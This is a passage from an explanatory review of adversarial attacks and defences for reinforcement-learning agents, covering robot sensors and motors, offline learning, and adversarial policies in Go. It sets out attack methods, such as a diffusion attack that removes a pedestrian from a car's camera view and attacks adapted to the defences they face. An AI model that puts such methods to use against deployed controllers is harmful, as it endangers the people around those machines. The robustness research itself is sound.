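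The attacks' formulas may be another reason. To avoid an alarm, an attacker should choose a false reading close to the detector's reconstruction of it. The published formulas for three of the four attacks instead reward a large distance between this reconstruction and the true reading, which could just as well set off the alarm. The 28% loss is therefore a lower limit on the loss a well-informed attacker could cause.

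### Learning a policy from attacked recordings

The denoiser needs a finished policy to protect. Offline reinforcement learning can also train that policy from recordings, even if a different controller or a human made them. The main difficulty is that the agent cannot try actions during training. Suppose the recordings never show Half Cheetah folding its front leg, and the Q network values that action at 12 when its true value is 4. An agent that could run would try the action, fall and correct the estimate, but an offline agent keeps the error and learns to prefer the action. Offline algorithms therefore stay close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones.

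False readings make this worse, because an altered observation is slightly unfamiliar. If an engineer only smooths the Q function, so that neighbouring observations get similar values, a high value can spread from a safe state to a dangerous one nearby. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), short for robust offline reinforcement learning, addresses both problems by training ten Q networks on the recordings and adding three terms to the usual training objective.

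The first term smooths the Q functions. For each recorded observation, the software draws up to 20 random false versions within the budget and picks the one that changes Q the most unfavourably. The penalty is

0.8 × (change in Q)² if the false version has a higher value

0.2 × (change in Q)² if it has a lower value

If the true observation has a value of 10, a false version with a value of 12 gives a penalty of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and one with a value of 8 gives a penalty of only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An overestimate is more dangerous because it can steer the policy toward states it overvalues.

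The second term lowers the value of unfamiliar situations. The software pairs a false observation with the action the current policy would take there, and trains each Q network towards

its present estimate − λ × the standard deviation of the ten estimates

The ten networks start from different random weights, so their estimates are usually close together where there is plenty of data and spread out where there is little. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 and λ is 1, each network lowers its estimate by 2. The third term smooths the policy, much as in SA-PPO.

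Yang and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores run from 0 for a policy that acts at random to 100 for an expert. The attack tests used recordings of moderately good policies. The attacks were random noise, the gradient attack and the attack through Q, with budgets from 0 to 0.3. They ran the last two with both a simple search, which keeps the worst of 50 random readings, and a more thorough search, which improves 20 starting points by gradient steps. The table compares RORL with EDAC, a strong earlier method that also uses several Q networks. Each score is an average over the range of budgets.

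| Robot | EDAC, all attacks | RORL, all attacks | EDAC, thorough attack through Q | RORL, thorough attack through Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 40.0 | 43.6 | 25.0 | 28.2 |
| Walker2d | 59.7 | 71.2 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Hopper | 49.9 | 60.7 | 23.7 | 34.7 |

RORL was ahead on every robot, by a small margin on Half Cheetah and by more than 10 points overall on the other two. When trained with much smaller perturbations, it also did slightly better than EDAC when nobody attacked, averaging 85.7 over 15 sets of recordings compared with EDAC's 82.9.

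Most of the benefit on Walker2d came from the penalty on unfamiliar situations. Removing it lowered the overall score from 71.2 to 45.2, while removing policy smoothing lowered the score to 65.3 and removing Q-function smoothing lowered it to 68.7. Adding smoothing to EDAC without the penalty made it less robust overall. Half Cheetah did not need the penalty, because taking the lowest of ten Q values already made the agent cautious enough.

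Yang and colleagues also found that EDAC's Q function was so uneven that it misled attacks that relied on it, making EDAC look more robust than it was. When the attackers used the same Q functions against both agents, RORL's lead on Walker2d at the largest budget grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points. None of these tests included a learned attacker, so the results do not show how RORL would compare with ATLA in the worst case.

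### Smoothing without the extra caution

RORL depends on its ten Q networks. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, asked whether simpler offline algorithms can become robust with smoothing alone. They attacked recorded observations during training and added one of two penalties:

actor defence: (action from the false observation − action from the true one)²

critic defence: (Q of the false observation − Q of the true one)², for the same recorded action

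The first experiments measured how fragile the standard methods are, with an attack budget of 0.05. CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, lost 75% of its score on Walker2d under a version of the Robust Sarsa attack. To prepare, the attacker needed only 10,000 undisturbed steps, equivalent to 80 seconds on Walker2d.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the defences on TD3+BC, which combines TD3 with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. On a scale where 1 is expert level, it scored 0.87 without an attack. Under attack, its average score across attacks, robots and recordings was 0.53 without a defence, 0.55 with the critic defence and 0.57 with the actor defence. The defences therefore improved the score by at most 8%, even with the best of several penalty weights. Training took about three hours without a defence, four and a half with the actor defence and five and a half with the critic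 defence.

The averages hide large differences between sets of recordings. On Walker2d, with a mixture of moderate and expert runs, the critic defence raised the score under the strongest attack from 45 to 70, although the results varied a lot between training runs. With recordings from early in a policy's training, neither defence helped much, and the actor defence slightly lowered the average score under both attacks that used a Q function. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the critic defence needs recordings that are both varied and successful.

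These small gains fit Yang and colleagues' finding that smoothing did little for IQL, another simple offline algorithm. A running agent can correct its smoothed Q function when new experience shows that it overestimates returns in some state. Training on recordings alone requires another way to identify these likely overestimates, and RORL uses the disagreement between its networks.

### Repairing observations with diffusion models

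Both RORL and the defences of Nguyen and colleagues change how the policy learns. Later work has returned to repairing the observations, using diffusion models instead of autoencoders. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data in small steps. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses one to recover a robot's true state.

The model trains on recorded states with random noise added, not on attacks, real or simulated. It learns to predict the noise so that it can subtract it. Its inputs are the noisy observation, the agent's last action and the last four states the model restored. The last action is useful because it largely determines where the robot can be now. At each step of a run, the software restores the state 50 times in parallel and gives the policy the average.

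Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so small errors can build up. Training only on the true earlier states would not prepare the network for errors in its own estimates when it runs on the robot. Yang and Xu therefore train it on short sequences that make it continue from its own restored states. On Hopper, a version trained one step at a time became less and less accurate during a run, while one trained on six-step sequences stayed close to the true states.

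The same model can protect different policies. The table shows D4RL scores for three offline algorithms, using recordings collected while a policy was still learning. The three numbers are the scores without an attack, under the gradient attack, and under the gradient attack with DMBP.

| Algorithm | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 47.0 / 29.0 / 46.5 | 96.9 / 32.1 / 88.9 | 79.9 / 19.7 / 78.4 |
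| TD3+BC | 45.2 / 27.1 / 36.2 | 80.9 / 6.1 / 64.3 | 84.7 / 8.8 / 70.8 |
| RORL | 66.7 / 22.5 / 62.3 | 103.1 / 51.6 / 97.5 | 88.7 / 81.9 / 90.5 |

DMBP recovered most of the lost reward in almost every case. It also improved RORL, so repairing observations and training a cautious policy can complement each other. DMBP can also fill in missing readings. When Yang and Xu switched off one to five sensor readings at a time, agents using it lost little reward. An engineer may find this more useful than protection against sabotage, since real sensors often fail.

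The attacks in these tests were weak, though. The attacker took the denoiser into account but only picked the worst of 20 random readings. In the RORL experiments, replacing a random search with a gradient search reduced RORL's score on Walker2d from 91.0 to 56.9. DMBP might lose a similar amount against a thorough attacker.

The method also assumes that the first state of a run is known exactly. That is reasonable if an operator places the robot in a fixed starting position, but not if a sensor has been giving wrong readings since the robot was switched on. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP does poorly without a true starting state, and adds a forecasting model that removes constant errors first. It also notes that an engineer must set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and size of noise, which is difficult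 when an attacker chooses the noise.

In *Robust Q-Learning against State Perturbations*, the agent makes a similar repair by estimating which true states could lie behind its observation, then chooses an action that is safe for the plausible ones. According to the paper, training takes about as much computation as smoothing, and much less than training against a live attacker would take in large environments.

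### Good recordings

All these methods assume that someone has already obtained a competent policy or a good set of recordings without causing too much harm. Xiong and colleagues start with policies trained by ordinary trial and error in a simulator. On a real robot, their method would remove only the danger that an attacker adds.

The assumption is easier to meet when machines are already in use. A delivery company could record its robots during their normal work, and insulin pumps could supply data during ordinary care. Patients would be asked to share their records rather than to wear a pump that an attacker controls.

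The recordings do not have to show an expert, but they must contain some useful behaviour. With recordings of moderately good runs on Hopper, imitation alone scored 54.1 and RORL scored 104.8. With recordings of random actions, RORL scored between 21 and 31 on the three robots, compared with 105 to 115 with expert recordings.

Expert recordings have a different weakness. They cover few states, so a network trained only on them learns little about other states. With expert recordings of Hopper, DMBP lowered RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4 under one attack through Q. DMBP worked much better with recordings from a policy's whole learning period, which include its early mistakes. Recordings of a finished policy that makes no mistakes are the safest to collect, but they may be the least useful for learning to repair observations.

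The recordings also have to be accurate. A denoiser trained on data from a faulty sensor, or on data someone has tampered with, will treat the corruption as normal. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that recordings from sensors and people usually contain errors, and that earlier methods work poorly when the states are wrong or when several parts of the data are wrong at once. It uses a diffusion model to repair the recordings before training begins.

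Nakanishi and colleagues leave recorded data out of their study because of such difficulties. They assume that an engineer does not have enough of it, which is realistic for a new machine but not for one that thousands of people already use.

### Familiar attacks

The second assumption is that real attacks resemble the ones the software simulated. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, all four attacks changed the readings within the same size limit, so the two that the denoiser had not trained on differed from the training attacks only in how they chose their changes. A denoiser also cannot undo a physical push or a change to a command on its way to the motors, because the sensor readings are still accurate in those cases.

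*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that many defences for agents that see through a camera look strong only because the usual attacks hardly change what an image shows. Even with a budget that lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 15/255 of its range, a pedestrian in the picture stays in the same place. The attack only adds noise, which a diffusion model is good at removing.

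The paper's attack, SHIFT, generates a new image with its own diffusion model. One version removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Another shows the car a consistent series of images in which it has already passed the crossing. In both cases, the car drives on and hits the pedestrian. The attacker steers generation towards images that trigger actions with a low Q value, and rejects any that look unrealistic using an autoencoder, the same kind of network Xiong and colleagues use to detect attacks.

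The SHIFT attack cut the reward of defended agents by more than half in several environments, including agents that used diffusion models to repair their observations. SHIFT's own diffusion model trains only on images from undisturbed runs, so attackers can benefit from clean recordings as much as defenders. However, the tests assume an attacker with extensive access, who knows the policy and all its defences, sees the true state at every moment and can replace the whole camera image.

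Training against a live attacker would not automatically solve this problem. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026) describes a defence that first trains an agent without attacks, then fine-tunes it while an attacker falsifies its observations. The agent has to know the attack budget, or an upper limit on it, and the paper excludes diffusion attacks that exceed this budget. If the attacker used in training never removes a pedestrian from the observations, the agent will not be prepared for an attacker that does, whether it trains on recordings or in a moving car.

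## Whether data without attacks can teach an agent to withstand them

The case for recorded data assumes that clean data contain what an agent needs to know about attacks. This depends largely on where the attack enters. A false sensor reading changes which action the policy chooses but not what that action does to the robot, whereas a weakened motor or a push changes what happens after the policy chooses an action.

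### What clean data have to cover

Because the action itself works as usual, clean data can show what a false reading leads to, provided that they meet two conditions:

- In each state, they include the actions an attacker could trigger within the attack budget.
- They also include the states these actions lead to, the actions an attacker could trigger there, and so on.

WocaR-RL and the denoiser from Xiong and colleagues train on undisturbed runs and depend on these conditions. The second condition is harder to meet because a robot that runs well rarely stumbles, so its recordings rarely show how to recover.

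*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that an agent may never make up for such a gap. The paper's example has two states, which can be pictured as a robot being upright or stumbling. The robot earns 1 point for each of three steps it spends upright, and it never stumbles in undisturbed practice. If it stumbles, it can try one of two recovery movements. Suppose one works with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2, and an attacker can shift 10% of the probability towards the worse outcome at every step. In the worst case, an agent that knows the better movement expects 2.79 points, and one that guesses wrong expects 2.72. The difference is small in a run this short, but no amount of undisturbed practice removes it, and it grows with the length of the task.

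Very rare stumbles hardly help, because a robot that stumbled with a probability of 2⁻³⁰ per step would do so about once in a billion steps. A recording that includes stumbles solves the problem, even if nobody caused them on purpose.

Lu and colleagues also found an exception in which undisturbed practice can be enough. If the worst state is worth nothing, for instance because a fall ends the run, the agent has nothing to learn there. But the attacker in their theory can move the robot into any state, so it would always choose the fall. An attacker with a small budget may only be able to cause a stumble, and then it matters whether the agent knows how to recover.

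### A motor that loses torque

Suppose a joint needs a torque of 1.0 to keep the robot moving, and a fault makes its motor lose 30% of the torque the policy commands. The policy must now command 1.0 / 0.7, or about 1.43. Recordings of the healthy robot contain only commands near 1.0, and offline algorithms are designed to stay close to recorded actions. TD3+BC, for example, penalizes an action by its squared distance from the recorded one, which is about 0.18 for a command of 1.43. No recorded reward makes up for this penalty, because the recordings contain no run in which the robot needed the larger command.

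Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, turned this reasoning into a lemma. Many offline algorithms keep the new policy π close to the policy π_β that produced the recordings:

D(π, π_β) ≤ d

Here, D measures how much the two policies' choices of action differ, and d is the largest difference allowed. The lemma applies when the recordings contain only undisturbed runs and, in some states, the agent can maintain its performance under attack only with commands outside this limit. Such an algorithm then cannot generally be expected to learn the right response from the recordings alone.

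The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, so the dispute is about how often the second condition holds. Ayabe and colleagues accept that it fails if the recordings already cover the necessary commands. A common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. If the recorded torques average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving the average to 1.43 gives a divergence of about 9.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.37, so more varied recordings can bring a response that was far outside the limit well inside it.

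The recordings are also more informative than the lemma suggests. They show what happens when the joint delivers a torque of 1.0, which is what a weakened motor delivers when the policy commands 1.43. An engineer who knows that the fault scales the command could therefore calculate the fault's effect from clean data and apply the limit to the delivered torque instead of the commanded torque. Tessler and colleagues did something similar when they introduced their blended attack only in the calculations and kept nearly all of its benefit.

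This shortcut has limits. The policy's input does not state whether the motor is faulty, and a command of 1.43 is too much for a healthy motor, so the policy has to output a compromise or detect the fault from the robot's recent movements. A motor also has a maximum torque. Half Cheetah's commands cannot exceed 1, so if a stride needs 0.9 and the motor loses 30% of its torque, the required command of 1.29 is out of range. The robot then needs a different gait, which the recordings may not contain.

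Pushes are harder still, because there may be no combination of joint torques that moves the robot as a push on its torso would. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out what recordings must contain when the outcome depends on both the agent's action and the attacker's. In their example, each side has two choices. We can think of the agent's as a cautious and a bold gait, and the attacker's as pushing or holding back:

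| Agent's choice | Attacker pushes | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious gait | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bold gait | 0 or 1, not recorded | 0.75 |

If the missing value is 0, the cautious gait is better in the worst case, scoring 0.25 points while the bold gait scores 0. If it is 1, the bold gait is better, with 0.75 points to the cautious gait's 0.25. More recordings of the other three combinations cannot determine the missing value. Cui and Du proved that, in general, recordings must include the best agent against every attacker and every agent against the best attacker, not just the best pair.

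Data collected without attacks don't show what an attack does, so they can teach an agent to withstand one only when combined with knowledge of its effects. For false observations, that knowledge is already available, because the attacker affects the outcome only through the agent's own action. For weakened motors, it comes from knowing the fault, and for pushes, it comes from an accurate model of the robot's physics.

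### How offline policies cope with faulty motors

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) had earlier measured how policies trained without attacks cope with such faults. In their simulated tests, the attacker multiplied each motor's command by a factor that stayed the same for the whole run. The factors could range from 0.7 to 1.3 on Hopper and Half Cheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 on Ant.

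The researchers used differential evolution to find the most damaging factors. This search starts with random sets of factors, combines them into new ones and keeps those that reduce the reward most. Scoring each set requires running the agent under attack, so 45 sets over 30 generations on Hopper require at least 1,350 attacked runs.

The researchers trained three offline algorithms on each of three kinds of recordings and compared them with three algorithms that learn by running the agent. The table gives the average rewards for each group without an attack and under the most damaging attack they found.

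| Training, always without attacks | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 2,533 / 376 | 10,814 / 595 | 4,467 / −1,280 |
| Expert and moderate recordings | 2,289 / 462 | 9,756 / 1,817 | 4,323 / 1,459 |
| Moderate recordings | 1,733 / 649 | 5,536 / 3,281 | 3,980 / 1,711 |
| Running the agent | 3,039 / 426 | 7,187 / 4,180 | 5,641 / 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable because they never get feedback on the effects of their own actions. The results with expert recordings on Half Cheetah and Ant fit this explanation, but with moderate recordings, the offline policies did better under attack than the agents trained online on Hopper and Ant. Some clean recordings can therefore protect an agent about as well as clean practice does.

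One explanation is that the moderate recordings cover a wider range of states and actions. When the researchers sorted the recorded states and actions into 100 groups, the moderate recordings of Half Cheetah and Ant were spread more evenly over the groups than the expert ones. On Hopper, the two kinds were spread almost equally, yet the reward under attack still rose from 376 to 649, so coverage is probably not the only cause. A slower gait may also be easier to keep up when the torques are wrong.

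The researchers also attacked the recorded data. They multiplied the recorded actions by the most damaging factors, left the rewards and next states unchanged, and trained new policies on the altered data. These policies failed even without an attack, averaging 454 points on Hopper, 857 on Half Cheetah and 1,069 on Ant. Changing the recorded actions at random had little effect on robustness.

The altered recordings probably taught the agent to use too little torque. Multiplying a recorded torque of 1.0 by 0.7 pairs a torque of 0.7 with a full stride that actually took 1.0. An agent that learns from this pairing commands too little torque even on a healthy robot, and a faulty motor reduces it further, to 0.49. To teach the agent to compensate, the software would have to change the recorded command to 1.43, which a faulty motor would reduce to 1.0. Ayabe and colleagues did not test this correction,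 so their result is evidence only against careless changes to recorded actions. Methods that falsify recorded observations, such as RORL, avoid the mistake because each recorded action stays paired with its true outcome.

### Fine-tuning under attack

In 2025, Ayabe and colleagues combined recordings with live attacks. Training had three stages:

1. The agent learned from expert recordings with TD3+BC.
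2. The software searched for motor faults that did the most damage to this policy, and saved them.
3. The agent ran for another million steps and met the saved faults with a fixed probability, 50% on Hopper and 10% on Half Cheetah and Ant. It no longer had to stay close to the recorded actions.

For comparison, they fine-tuned other agents with no faults or with random faults, and trained some under attack from the start. The table gives D4RL scores without an attack, then under attack.

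| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Recordings, then undisturbed running | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Recordings, then random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Recordings, then attacks | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |
| Attacks from the start | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |

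These results are the strongest evidence for using attacked data to train agents against action attacks. On Hopper, training in runs without attacks raised the score under attack by only 3 points, while training in runs under attack raised it by 70. The agent seems to have needed experience of the attacks, not just experience beyond the recorded data.

The results for the other two robots are less clear. On Half Cheetah, data from undisturbed running alone produced two thirds of the improvement, and data with random faults produced more than nine tenths. On Ant, undisturbed running produced about half of the improvement and random faults about two thirds. Random faults are usually gentler on a machine than deliberate attacks, so an engineer might accept the somewhat lower score.

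The tests also favor the fine-tuned agents. The researchers searched for new faults for the evaluation, but they searched against the original offline policy, so only the offline agent faced an attack designed for it. The fine-tuned agents' scores of 83.5, 55.3 and 91.6 are therefore not worst-case returns, and a search against those agents might find faults that lower their scores further. In the 2024 evaluation, a PPO agent that had never trained under attack earned 5,985 points on Half Cheetah under attack, which is about 50 on the scale used here and not far below 55.3.

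In a further test, the robustness was specific to the kind of attack used in training. The attacker chose new factors at every step instead of one fixed set per run, again targeting the original offline agent and calculating the factors from its Q function. An Ant agent that had trained on fixed faults for 3 million steps scored 49.6 under this attack, while the offline policy it started from scored 72.1. An agent that had trained on the step-by-step attack scored 97.1.

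All of these experiments ran in the MuJoCo simulator, so the "online" stage put no real machine at risk. On a real Hopper, half a million steps would take a little over an hour under attack, compared with about 22 hours for ATLA. Learning from recordings first could therefore greatly reduce the time a robot spends under live attack. The robot would still fall, though. The offline Hopper policy averaged 424 points under attack, which a robot would earn by standing still for three and a half seconds.

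### Adjusting how often attacks occur

The fixed probability of attack has a cost, because an agent that meets too many faults can forget how to run without them. Ayabe and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive schedule. The software regularly measures the agent's score R under the current probability of attack q, smooths it, and changes q in proportion to the improvement:

smoothed score = 0.9 × R + 0.1 × previous smoothed score

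new q = q + η × (smoothed score − previous smoothed score)

The result always stays between 0 and 1, and η sets how quickly the schedule reacts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the previous smoothed score was 0.60 and the agent now scores 0.70. The smoothed score rises to 0.69, so with η = 0.7 the probability of attack rises by 0.7 × 0.09, or about 6 percentage points. If the agent gets worse, attacks become rarer.

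After 3 million steps, the agents had these scores without and under attack:

| Schedule | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 76.5 / 79.1 | 88.7 / 76.4 | 123.7 / 117.7 |
| Adaptive | 97.5 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 75.1 | 130.8 / 118.5 |

The adaptive schedule preserved more nominal performance with about the same robustness. But progress was uneven. On Hopper, the score without an attack was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million.

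The researchers set up the two schedules so that agents met attacks equally often on average, so the benefit came from the timing of the attacks. The adaptive schedule would therefore subject a real robot to no fewer attacked steps than the steadily rising one. Ayabe and colleagues also prove that a change in q is "safe" if the agent's latest improvement outweighs the effect of more frequent attacks. Here "safe" means only that the expected return does not decrease, so the robot can still fall over.

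### Calculating or imagining the missing transitions

Opponents of live attacks can reply that software can fill the gaps in the recordings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) does this without an attacker, by adjusting the value of each recorded action for the worst case. Suppose an action led to a state worth 10 in 90% of recorded cases and to one worth 4 in the rest. Its ordinary expected value is 9.4. If up to 20% of the outcomes could be replaced by a failure worth 0, the worst case is that all of the replaced outcomes were worth 10, and the value falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.4.

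An agent trained on such values avoids actions whose good outcomes are unreliable. But the calculation treats every unknown disturbance as a failure, so the agent cannot learn from it how to recover from a disturbance or compensate for a weak motor.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, instead train neural networks to predict the robot's next state and reward, and use this learned model as both simulator and attacker:

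1. The model learns to predict the recorded transitions.
2. Starting from recorded states, the agent runs for two or five steps inside the model.
3. The agent learns from a mixture of recorded and simulated steps.
4. The software changes the model so that the agent's expected return falls, with a penalty if the model no longer predicts the recordings well.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

This is the same alternation as in RARL, but the robot does not move during training. Where recordings are plentiful, the penalty keeps the model accurate. Elsewhere the model can become adversarial, and the agent learns to be careful in unfamiliar situations.

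On twelve sets of recordings from simulated robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9 points on the D4RL scale, compared with 64.4 for the best earlier method. Removing the imagined attacker, which makes hostile changes to the model, lowered the average to 57.9. RAMBO did worse than most of its rivals on recordings that included expert runs. It also did poorly at guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, averaging 11 points compared with 63 for IQL.

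However, the main tests took place without an attack, so they show that RAMBO learns well from recordings, not that it withstands attackers. The theory behind it also covers only the environment that produced the recordings. With high probability, the agent's value in the worst model is a lower bound on its value in that environment, but the bound may not hold if the environment changes, for example because a robot's motor is damaged.

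RAMBO may even discourage the right response to a weak motor. Its model is most pessimistic where the recordings are sparse, so if they contain only commands near 1.0, the agent would learn to avoid the command of around 1.43 that it needs. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) generates additional data with two policies that act against each other, which gives the attacker its own actions. But a model trained only on clean data has no basis for predicting how those actions would affect a real robot, unless they amount to actions the robot has already tried.

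### Recordings that already contain an opponent

Some recordings do include an opponent's moves, for example when other drivers cut in front of a car. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to learn from such recordings. A decision transformer is a neural network that learns to predict which action goes with a desired return. To get good behaviour, the engineer specifies a high return.

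This can fail badly if the high returns in the recordings came from weak opponents. In one test, the agent chooses among three bets and an opponent decides the outcome. The first bet returns 5 or −15, the second 1 or −6, and the third always 1. An ordinary decision transformer asked for a return of 5 chooses the first bet, because only that bet ever returned 5, and a competent opponent then makes it lose 15.

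The new method, ARDT, replaces the recorded returns with estimates of the worst case before training the transformer. It fits these estimates with a lopsided penalty that makes an overestimate cost 99 times as much as an equally large underestimate. If both outcomes are equally common in the recordings, the estimate for the first bet is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−15) = −14.8

The method assigns −5.93 to the second bet and 1 to the third, so the agent learns to choose the third. For longer games, the method alternates between the recorded opponent reply that is worst for the agent and the agent's best recorded answer to that reply.

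ARDT does not learn to withstand a worst-case opponent when the recordings lack the strongest replies. Tang and colleagues tested it on the board game Connect Four, with recordings that mixed nearly random and nearly perfect play. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent that made the best move 70% of the time and otherwise moved at random, ARDT came out about even, averaging 0.02, while an ordinary decision transformer averaged −0.57. Against a perfect opponent, ARDT lost every game, although it always moved first and the first player can force a win.

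In the robot tests, an attacker blended its own actions into the agent's, as in the work of Tessler and colleagues. ARDT had the highest worst-case return in five of nine comparisons with two other decision transformers. But Tang and colleagues made the recordings by training agents against live attackers in a simulator and then recording both sides, so the method still needs attacked rollouts. It lets engineers reuse rollouts that traffic or an earlier experiment has already supplied, but it doesn't help someone who must avoid collecting them.

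### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies compares broad clean data with live attacks under equal conditions. The test could take place in a simulator that stands in for the real machine, with the same learning algorithm and the same total number of steps for four agents:

- one that learns from expert recordings
- one that learns from clean recordings with deliberately varied torques, using an offline algorithm that limits the delivered torque and calculates the worst fault
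- one that learns from recordings and then from random disturbances
- one that learns from recordings and then from a live attacker

The researchers would then train new attackers against each finished agent, with separate tests for false readings, weak motors and pushes. Varying the torques would also make a real robot stumble, so they should record falls during data collection as well as final rewards.

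If the coverage argument is right, the second agent should roughly match the fourth against false readings and against motor faults it can compensate for. If it does clearly worse against these, agents need to experience the attacks themselves, and the case for live attackers is stronger than the coverage argument implies. The second agent should do worse than the fourth against pushes unless someone supplies an accurate model of their effects. If it roughly matched the fourth without one, there would be little reason to attack a real robot during training.

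## Whether robust agents withstand attackers they have not met

An engineer has to attack an agent to find out how robust it is, whatever data it has learned from. The worst-case return is the lowest average return under any attacker within the budget. Researchers can't try every attacker, so they report the lowest result among those they try. This robustness score is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return. For example, the ATLA agent on Ant looked robust until Sun and colleagues attacked it with PA-AD.

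Unfamiliar attackers are a problem for every approach in the dispute. Training against an attacker may teach an agent to resist only that attacker, and an agent trained without one may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a defence against old attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker may know about the defence, so a serious test needs adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it. Suppose a filter gives the policy the average of the last three readings. An attacker who doesn't know this might shift the readings by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which moves the average by only about 0.03. An attacker who does know can shift all three by +0.1, which moves the average by the full 0.1.

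A learned attacker adapts by training against the finished agent, including any filter or memory. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that engineers normally freeze a safety-critical system once they have validated it. Freezing it prevents new faults but also gives an attacker a fixed target to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues ran an adaptive test on their denoiser, but not every defence is tested this way. Czempin and Gleave note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) that a 2021 study hardened agents against strong attackers but never trained a new attacker against the hardened agents.

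### Learning one attacker's habits

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain how training against a single attacker can backfire. For example, a robot learns to walk east while an attacker blows wind at it from the north or south. If the attacker always does the same thing in the same state, the robot learns when and which way to lean. When the wind stops or comes from the other side, leaning makes the robot unstable.

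In one experiment, agents trained against an attacker that could add at most 0.25 to each torque, on a scale from −1 to 1. The training was repeated from different random starting points, and each agent then faced the attackers from other runs. Each agent did well against its own attacker but very badly against the others, although all the attackers had the same limits. Agents that had trained against three attackers, one chosen at random for each rollout, also coped with attackers from other runs.

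The researchers then changed the friction of individual body parts, with no attacker present. These are the average rewards over ten training runs:

| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One attacker | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three attackers | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five attackers | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

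Training took the same total number of steps in every case, so the extra attackers added no running time. They helped a great deal on Hopper but hardly at all on Ant, where domain randomisation did best. The swap is a milder test than training a new attacker against the finished agent, so it does not show that three attackers are enough.

Gleave and colleagues did train new attackers, in games between two simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which agents practise against copies or earlier versions of each other. The attacker controlled the blocker and trained for 20 million steps. It never learned to stand up, but it won 86% of games by lying on the ground in contorted positions, while a normal blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the attacker's position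 from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so its weakness was how it reacted to what it observed.

Training the runner further against this attacker reduced the attacker's wins to about 10%. But a new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won about as often as the first had before the extra training, this time by physically getting in the runner's way.

Czempin and Gleave tried to prevent this by training an agent against a population of opponents. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. Agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to attackers that had trained for an average of fewer than 15 million. Training against 20 to 80 opponents generally increased the number of steps an attacker needed, though the results were noisy. In a second game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

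This defence makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and it requires a lot of training. Each opponent trains for 25 million steps, as does the agent, so using 80 opponents takes 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion.

### What happened in Go

The board game Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also adversarial, so preparing for a hostile opponent does not have to make a program worse.

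*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is, so the attacker can surround and capture it. One of the paper's authors learned to win this way without a computer.

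*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. This extra training took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

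They also found a different kind of weakness. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position.

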